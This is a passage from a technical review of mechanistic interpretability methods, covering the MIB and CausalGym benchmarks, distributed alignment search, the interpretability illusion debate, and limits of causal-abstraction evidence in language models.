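Masked SAE features never scored higher on average across layers than masked neurons. At the best layer they were sometimes ahead, but only by one percentage point. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma and Llama, which earlier researchers had trained to reconstruct activations rather than isolate these variables. A concept that an SAE splits across many features, or combines with another concept, can be as hard to select as one spread over neurons.

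Swapping SAE features also cannot change part of the activation, because every swap keeps the base input's reconstruction error. For the letter in Gemma-2, masked neurons reached 99% at the best layer and SAE features only 90%. Swapping the complete vector after the last layer gives 100%, so an SAE that reconstructed it perfectly could also reach 100% by swapping every feature. The reconstruction error may account for some of the gap between neurons and SAE features, although the mask could also have trained poorly on so few questions.

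### The carry and the two name signals

The carry was the hardest variable to find. With pairs that differed only in the carry, both DAS and whole-vector swaps seemed to find it at the last token in Llama's middle layers. But in these pairs, changing the carry always changes the tens digit of the answer, so a site that holds that digit would also pass. On random pairs, which separate the two, the swaps failed completely.

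Llama may not use a carry, or it may represent one non-linearly. Gemma's results were worse, possibly because its tokenizer splits a two-digit number into two tokens, while Llama's keeps it as one.

For names in GPT-2 Small, the high-level model predicts the logit difference from two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

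Each signal is normally 1 and becomes −1 when a swap reverses it. Reversing only the name signal should therefore lower the difference from 2.82 to 1.29. The researchers looked for each signal in the outputs of four attention heads and measured the average squared error of the predictions.

| Method | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Masked neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
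| Whole head outputs | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Looking inside the heads helped with both signals. But a squared error of 2.08 means a typical error of about 1.4, nearly as large as the 1.5 change that the name signal should cause.

### CausalGym

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 language tasks, uses pairs of short sentences that call for different next words, such as a singular and a plural subject that need different verbs. Each method proposes a direction to swap, and the benchmark measures how far the swap shifts the model's preference from one word to the other. For each layer, it keeps the method's score at the part of the sentence where the swap works best, then averages these scores over layers.

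DAS also comes first on CausalGym. But the shift in preference that CausalGym measures has no upper limit, unlike the accuracy scores in RAVEL and most of MIB. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole vector. CausalGym covers many more grammatical tasks than MIB but doesn't include tasks like arithmetic or science questions.

### The 2025 shared task

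The BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams entered eight methods for locating circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating causal variables.

One circuit team combined existing methods. Its strongest entry averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask initialized with EAP's scores. On the names task, this entry had a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP with blended prompts. The team submitted results for only three of the 11 combinations of task and model.

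Another team improved how a circuit is selected after scoring. A connection can have a positive score in one sample of prompts and a negative score in another, so they resampled the training data many times and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the most positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores were largest in absolute value. The combined method had a higher CPR than EAP with blended prompts in seven of nine combinations. On simple multiple choice in Llama, however, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline.

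The third team scored entire paths from input to output. Its method did well on names in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD of 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 was not much better than random.

Small differences in these results are unreliable. The report attributes all the scores to the private test, but the baseline scores are identical to MIB's published scores on the public test.

Both entries in the causal-variable track added non-linear functions to DAS during training. The simpler one raised the average for Llama's city attributes by 9 to 12 percentage points, to 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language. It scored 53% on the carry, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. The report recommends further checks that such flexible methods find variables the model actually uses. Neither entry covered the name task or the science questions.

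### Entries from 2026

The leader in 2026 was a new kind of learned mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard's hidden test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method works as follows:

1. Give every connection a score of zero.
2. At each training step, pick a random number of connections to keep, k.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A connection with a low weight takes most of its value from the source.
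4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the base prompt's answer as strongly as possible.

Because k changes during training, one run produces a ranking that works for circuits of every size. An ordinary mask needs a new run for each size, which the researchers estimate takes about 50 times as much computation.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model did. This makes them poor copies of the model, even though they are very good at producing the answer. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for rewarding this, and point out that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with more than half of the connections make up half of the range of sizes it averages over, while those with up to 1% make up only a hundredth.

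They propose a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. A circuit does not score higher on it by exaggerating the model's preference.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with the leading method's published circuits on MIB's public test, and JuntaLearner had a better CMD. JuntaLearner learns which groups of components do the most damage when patched at the same time, starting with large groups and gradually shrinking them. Its circuits also scored better on how much performance the model loses without them and on how much of that loss is specific to the task.

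Better estimates can also help. The multi-step form of Zhang and Wang's second-order correction beat both plain EAP and EAP with blended prompts on CPR and CMD in five of six combinations, all except names in Gemma-2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that relevance patching also worked well for scoring connections in Llama-3.1.

### What the scores leave out

MIB's scores don't include running time. Mueller and colleagues left out baselines that took more than a week, and for the larger models their learned mask needed more memory than an 80 GB GPU has. The tables therefore have gaps where a method was impractical, but two methods with similar scores can still differ greatly in the time and memory they need. The gaps in the shared task are harder to interpret, because a team may have lacked access to GPUs before the deadline.

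The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and exact patching was feasible only for GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 and the network with a known circuit. The methods may rank differently on much larger models.

The benchmark is also of little use for studying why models make mistakes. The circuit track focuses on tasks that the models mostly get right, and the variable track discards every pair in which the model answers either prompt incorrectly. For example, Gemma-2 gets 35% of the addition problems wrong, and the search for its carry variable excludes all of them.

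## Effects that the intervention creates

Intervening on a site can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use, so the change may not show what the site normally does. This can happen when a researcher overwrites part of an activation and keeps the rest, because the result may be a vector that no prompt would produce. The risk is greatest with learned subspaces, because training can select any change that gives the desired output.

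### A direction that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network that returns its input, x. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

The first unit varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

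Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, so the base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps only the part of the activation along h₁ + h₂, the direction halfway between the first two units. The source is 4 higher than the base in h₁ and equal to it in h₂. The swap splits this difference evenly between the two units, adding 2 to each. The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the swap did not change h₃.

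Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping only along the perpendicular direction, h₁ − h₂, adds 2 to h₁ and subtracts 2 from h₂, so the output is −3. The full replacement swaps both directions, and their effects of +4 and −4 cancel.

DAS has no reason to prefer h₃ to h₁ + h₂, because it trains on the network's output and both give 5.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

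An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in its middle layer but outputs only 768 numbers. The disconnected directions in the middle layer, which have no effect on the output, therefore form a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task.

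The source prompts had the same two names in the opposite order, so swapping the signal should make the model prefer "John". The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's middle layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how far the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

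| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

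The direction in the MLP shows the same pattern as h₁ + h₂. Swapping the activation along this direction had a sizeable effect, but replacing the whole MLP activation had no effect of the expected sign. Most of the direction's effect also vanished without the part that does not affect the MLP's output. What the MLP passed to the later heads normally distinguished the two name orders only weakly, but after the swap it distinguished them strongly.

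The test sentences used names, objects and a template that were not in the training data, so overfitting does not explain the result. A subspace of 100 dimensions had a slightly larger effect than the single direction. The researchers also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more, so the effect seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP learned.

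The pattern was stronger when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. For each pair of facts, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP's activations to change an answer, such as "Paris" to "Rome". Intervening along this direction changed the answer, but it no longer did once they removed the direction's disconnected part. Replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The same mechanism could let a model edit succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

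The residual stream was the success case. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three heads that use the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction hardly changed the intervention's effect. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. The heads that produce the signal also wrote to the learned direction.

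Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers have added at a token passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. They expect the illusion in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. Such an MLP receives the feature, so some disconnected direction in its middle layer probably varies with it, and some other direction can usually push the output the right way.

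### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats these effects as facts about how networks represent information. It argues that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part too.

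They use the three-unit network to argue that h₃ fails the removal test. The direction h₃ is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. By their calculation, swapping along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, while swapping along h₃ moves it to 5.

The remainder in that calculation has length 0.45, but swapping the part of an activation along a direction requires a direction of length 1. The rescaled remainder is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap then gives 5, so h₃ passes the test after all.

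However, h₁ + h₂ also passes. The output depends on only one direction in this network, and removing the disconnected part of h₁ + h₂ leaves that direction. The test can distinguish the two only if h₁ and h₂ form a separate component, like an MLP, and h₃ bypasses it, like the residual stream. Removing the disconnected part of h₁ + h₂ then leaves h₂, and swapping h₂ doesn't change the output.

The verdict therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and show that h₁ + h₂ can play the role of h₃ if the three units are described in rotated axes. But they argue that MLPs and attention heads have noticeably different functions in real models, so the boundaries between them are meaningful.

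Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right, but intervening on the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of its answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve while the model's behaviour hardly changes, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

The warning about percentages is fair, but the example is far from GPT-2's usual behaviour here. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. If that difference fell by 46.7%, the right name would still be about 6 times as likely. Several heads contribute to the signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

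Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Many directions could do that, and they would probably not work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and scored it by accuracy. DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher who compared these scores would have chosen the right location. Within layer 8, accuracy was about 11% at the input, 48% at the attention block's output and 69% at the layer's output. No single head scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads.

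The original experiments show that DAS can find a repeatable effect in a component that contributes almost nothing as a whole, but not that DAS usually leads researchers to the wrong place. The reply shows that comparing accuracy across locations would have avoided the mistake in this case. However, the MLP's accuracy rose to 13% with 100 dimensions, so a low score may not always be a clear warning.

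The remaining disagreement is over whether to describe the MLP as playing no part in the task or as containing two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first description, because the random MLP gave the same result and because near-perfect cancellation in every such layer would be surprising.

Another response is to choose subspaces that carry as little information as possible about one another, instead of choosing them for their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes this approach and tests the resulting subspaces in the residual stream. In the three-unit network, the coordinates along h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ are always equal, so this criterion would not put those two directions in separate subspaces.

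### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, even the direction that passed every test had a larger effect than the complete residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. To a first approximation, the effect of swapping along a direction d of length 1 is:

effect of d = (gradient · d) × (d · (source activation − base activation))

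If a set of perpendicular directions covers the whole activation, the effects of patching each direction add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network, the effects of h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃ are +4, −4 and +4. They sum to 4, the effect of replacing all three units. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together move the output in the opposite direction.

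The excess can be large. In the same network, the most effective direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), and swapping along it gives an output of 9.3 when the source's own answer is 5. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible ratio is:

largest effect of one direction / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation. In the three-unit network, θ is about 72 degrees, which gives a ratio of 2.1. On tasks with two fixed answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last token after the last layer, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

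The usual DAS loss falls as the predicted answer becomes more likely, so training keeps rewarding larger effects. To test whether this causes the excess, the researchers trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last token's state after the last layer. This site is a complete cut, where patching the whole state always has exactly the source's total effect, T.

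DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. Further runs started from the same initial directions and changed only the training objective, penalising the squared distance from T. Their median result was within 3.0% of T.

Another feature that works against the target could in principle have lowered the whole-state effect. In one check, the sentences in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. The excess tended to grow with model size within a model family.

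### Excess effects inside the network

At most other locations, the researchers had to measure the whole-state effect. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations they tested in six small models. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

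Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In the film review with the words "sweet" and "cherished", the learned direction at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.86 T, compared with about 0.1 T for the whole vector. The swap made the last token attend more to "cherished", but whole-state patching did not. With all later attention weights fixed at their base values, the learned effect dropped to 0.09 T. Across all locations, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

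Inside the network, training towards T still produced an excess, because most locations carry only part of T. Training towards the whole-state effect measured at each location removed most of the excess. Using the average difference between two classes of activations, which requires no training on the output, also removed most of it. These results are good evidence that the objective causes most of the excess. However, a direction trained to match the whole-state effect is not necessarily the one the network uses, because the comparison measures only the size of the effect and many directions can produce the same size.

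The comparison also works only for hypotheses that predict the source's own answer. In the addition example, a learned subspace for the carry should produce the predicted 32 more often than the whole vector does, so its higher accuracy would not be an excess of this kind. The same is true of the RAVEL tests.

### CausalGym and a three-step check

DAS exceeds the whole-state score on CausalGym, which changes what its lead on the benchmark means. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the benchmark's token positions, probes and average differences came close to that score on the affected tasks, but DAS stayed above it on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they tested.

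They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the locations where DAS did best. DAS's advantage at those locations accounted for its entire lead, so the lead did not come from finding better locations. CausalGym also reports each score minus the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models.

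Accuracy scores can hide the same problem. If whole-state patching already gets every test pair right, a learned direction cannot score higher, even if it pushes the logits further.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever is larger on the training pairs.
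2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned swap with later attention weights fixed. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of T. The first four rows come from the film review, and the last comes from a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination that ends in "I felt very".

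| Site | Whole-state effect | Learned effect | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last token, after the last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Fixing attention cannot replace the whole-state comparison, as the last row shows. Most of the learned effect in that row remains when attention is fixed, but whole-state patching gives no clear evidence that the network normally uses that site. At "sweet", the learned effect is smaller than the whole-state effect. This is not evidence against the direction, because the network may use the site together with others.

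The check measures how much of an effect the network produces when the site takes its complete source value. Both sides of the dispute over the illusion can use this measurement, but it does not settle whether to call the rest of the effect an illusion or a hidden capability.

### Activations outside the normal range

Dormant directions are one example of a wider problem, which is that an intervention can create an activation unlike any that the network produces from real inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it does.

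Such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations fill a circle of radius 1, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem for every swap. The researchers also measured the effect in language models, using average differences, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS. With all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

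An unusual activation created by an intervention can be harmless. If later layers don't use the unusual part, their output stays the same. Later layers may also use only the sign of a value, so replacing 3 with 0.2 makes no difference, even if 0.2 never normally occurs alongside the rest of the activation. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim a researcher is making. A change that leaves a layer's output intact may still mislead someone studying that layer's individual weights.

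The harmful cases involve parts of the network that are normally inactive. In a constructed example, the network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network sets negative values to zero. The two class A activations (a, b, c, d) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first activates only unit 1, and the second only unit 2. The class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units.

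A researcher now adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only unit 3. The network outputs A, as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

The same change can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts, so a researcher who tests only one context can miss them. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, which depends on both unit 3 and a value from the context. The patched network answers A when the context value is 0 but C when it is 0.9, even though 0.9 would not produce C without the patch.

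Their proposed remedy adds a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the variable values the patched activation is supposed to have. Training then penalises the distance and angle between the patched activation and this average:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from natural activations

For the swap that should change the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32, a suitable natural example would be 11 + 21. It has the same tens digits, the same last digit in the answer, and no carry.

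On the price-range task that earlier work used to study Alpaca, a small value of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial network with ten classes, training with only the distance term reduced the distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% for both this version and ordinary DAS. This version also did better than ordinary DAS when the subspace was trained on one group of classes and tested on another.

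The remedy requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The Alpaca dataset contained few, so the researchers had to generate them. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and harmful differences. Reducing the distance does not guarantee that every inactive unit stays inactive. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping along a learned direction never moves an activation further than whole-state patching, so measuring only the size of the change cannot reveal an unused route.

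### A checklist of controls

Four controls cover most of these problems, and each can miss something that another detects.

1. **Whole-state reference.** Patch the complete activation at the same site and report its effect beside the learned one. This would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, where the effects were −8% and 46.7%. If the hypothesis predicts an answer other than the source's, whole-state patching is still worth reporting, but a higher score for the learned subspace is what the researcher should expect.

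2. **Random direction.** Use a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and make the change as large as the learned one. Without this adjustment the control is too easy to beat. By the first-order formula, swapping along a random direction in a vector of 768 numbers has on average only 1/768 of the whole-state effect. Because a random direction also had no training, a harder control is to run the same training on a component with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did.

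3. **Held-out pairs.** Test on new names, facts and templates to find out whether the subspace works beyond its training examples. This would have been a useful addition to the factual experiment. It does not rule out an unused route, since the MLP direction worked on new sentences. Nor does it reliably remove the excess. With two-name sentences in new templates, DAS still exceeded T in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

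4. **Removal of the disconnected part.** For a direction v in an MLP's middle layer, calculate W⁺Wv, where W is the MLP's output matrix and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse. This keeps only the part of v that can affect the MLP's output. Rescale it to length 1 and repeat the swap. If most of the effect disappears, the original direction relied on variation that the network ignores. In the residual stream, the researcher first has to decide which later components count as readers, so the result is only as good as that choice.

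## What a passed test leaves unproved

Even if an alignment passes all four controls, the map used to find it may be flexible enough to fit any algorithm, other explanations may pass the same tests, and knowing the site may not help anyone change the model's behaviour.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

DAS re-expresses an activation by rotating it, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

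- The possible inputs form a list, as strings of text do, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

The researchers consider these reasonable for language models but acknowledge exceptions. For example, a model's last layer can in theory make some outputs unreachable.

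The addition example shows why such an alignment always exists. Every sum has its own activation, so the map can encode 17 + 25 with the carry in one coordinate and the identity of the sum in the others. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 gives "17 + 25 with a carry of 0", a combination that no prompt produces. The map can turn this combination back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer 32. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computes a carry, because the map works like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

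The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map: selections of single neurons, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but invertible by design. On the equality task from the original DAS experiments, rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, in which scores for the relations between objects fell sharply in the third layer. Reversible networks scored almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer indicated where the network represents the relations. With the most complex map, even an untrained network reached an IIA above 80%.

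They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing the right name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but reversible networks aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can already solve the task.

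### Three ways to restrict the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which cannot hold an arbitrary lookup table. This assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace, which is not true of the recurrent networks that distinguish some values by a vector's length. Linear maps may therefore miss what the network does, while unrestricted maps fit everything, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. The non-linear featurizers in the 2025 shared task gained accuracy by using less restricted maps. In some tests, even linear maps had an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

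Researchers could instead allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. In Pythia-410M, a reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and the rotation's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. A researcher could therefore report how complex a map must be to work. This assumes that a simple map is more likely to reflect the model's own encoding, and nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

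Comparing the network with an untrained copy makes this less arbitrary. The eight-layer map did as well on an untrained Pythia-410M as on the trained one, so its score isn't evidence of anything the model learned. The rotation did much better on the trained model.

Another response is to require the alignment to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA was low. This test is useful and requires no theory of how networks encode information, but it works only if the new inputs differ in a way that would expose memorisation. The maps had already passed on held-out sentences that shared names with the training data. Success on new names also doesn't rule out a dormant route, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 showed.

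### Many explanations for one small network

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms do this, including:

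- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is A + B, so it is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If 0 means "false" and anything higher means "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 means "true", it computes "A and B". Both interpretations fit its activations, and later neurons may be compatible with either.

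Starting from an algorithm didn't help. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

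These toy networks have two true-or-false inputs, which give only four cases apart from noise, so few swaps could distinguish the explanations. Richer tasks allow more tests. In GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues could rule out a formula that always gave the same answers as the right one. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

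Some researchers find this damaging because they want to know what the network actually does. Two explanations that assign different algorithms to the same neurons cannot both describe its steps. Choosing the simplest explanation helps little, since using one more neuron is hardly a reason to reject another explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out or to pass several kinds of test.

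Others think an explanation only has to be useful. If two accounts predict the model's behaviour and allow people to change it, either is acceptable. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the defence of DAS against the illusion argument as an appeal to this view.

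The physics comparison works only if the explanations agree on every prediction that matters. Two circuits that pass the same thousand swaps might disagree on the next one. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, therefore look for agreement among the explanations instead of a single winner:

1. List all the candidate models that fit the observations.
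2. Find an intervention on which at least two of them disagree, starting with the smallest changes.
3. Perform it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention up to a chosen size separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was on the list, every surviving model correctly predicts the result of every intervention up to that size, including those nobody ran.

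One experiment tested a procedure for certifying what a network uses to read an image. The networks were image classifiers that read three coloured digits. In the training images, the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit, so a network could use either colour or shape. Ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images, but they disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of edits to a single digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

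The test's weak point is its list of candidates. If a network bypasses a unit that every candidate relies on, the certificate can be wrong without any warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these faulty certificates. A complete list is also much harder to write for a language model than for a classifier with a few known variables.

### How precise an intervention score is

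Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a margin of error. The method treats the score as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. For *n* independent swaps, the true average is within this margin of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ:

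margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, so if the measured IIA is 90%, the true value could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. With 50 swaps, the margin is 19 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps. The formula is conservative because it covers any score between 0 and 1. If each swap either passes or fails, an exact binomial interval can be narrower.

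The formula also requires the researcher to choose *n* in advance. Someone who checks the score every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop when the score is high by chance. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks the score. The simplest version widens the margin at 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 9.5 points.

A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. If the bets against a value multiply the gambler's money by 20, the method rejects that value with 95% confidence. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps when the results varied little.

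Researchers can also run more tests on the kinds of swap that seem to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. If they test one kind three times as often as it occurs in the stated distribution, each of its results gets a third of the usual weight. In tests on small image classifiers and on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, the method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

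The guarantee covers only the distributions the researcher stated. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 is a milder test than swapping each with a probability of 0.5, and a certificate for one does not extend to the other. The guarantee also applies to the score rather than the explanation, so with enough swaps, even the eight-layer map on an untrained Pythia model would get an excellent certificate.

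### Where a fact is and where to edit it

A researcher who has found a site may want to edit the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the location of a fact predicts where an edit will work, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing with noise. They restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. They then used ROME to change the fact at a single layer, for example changing the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

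The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

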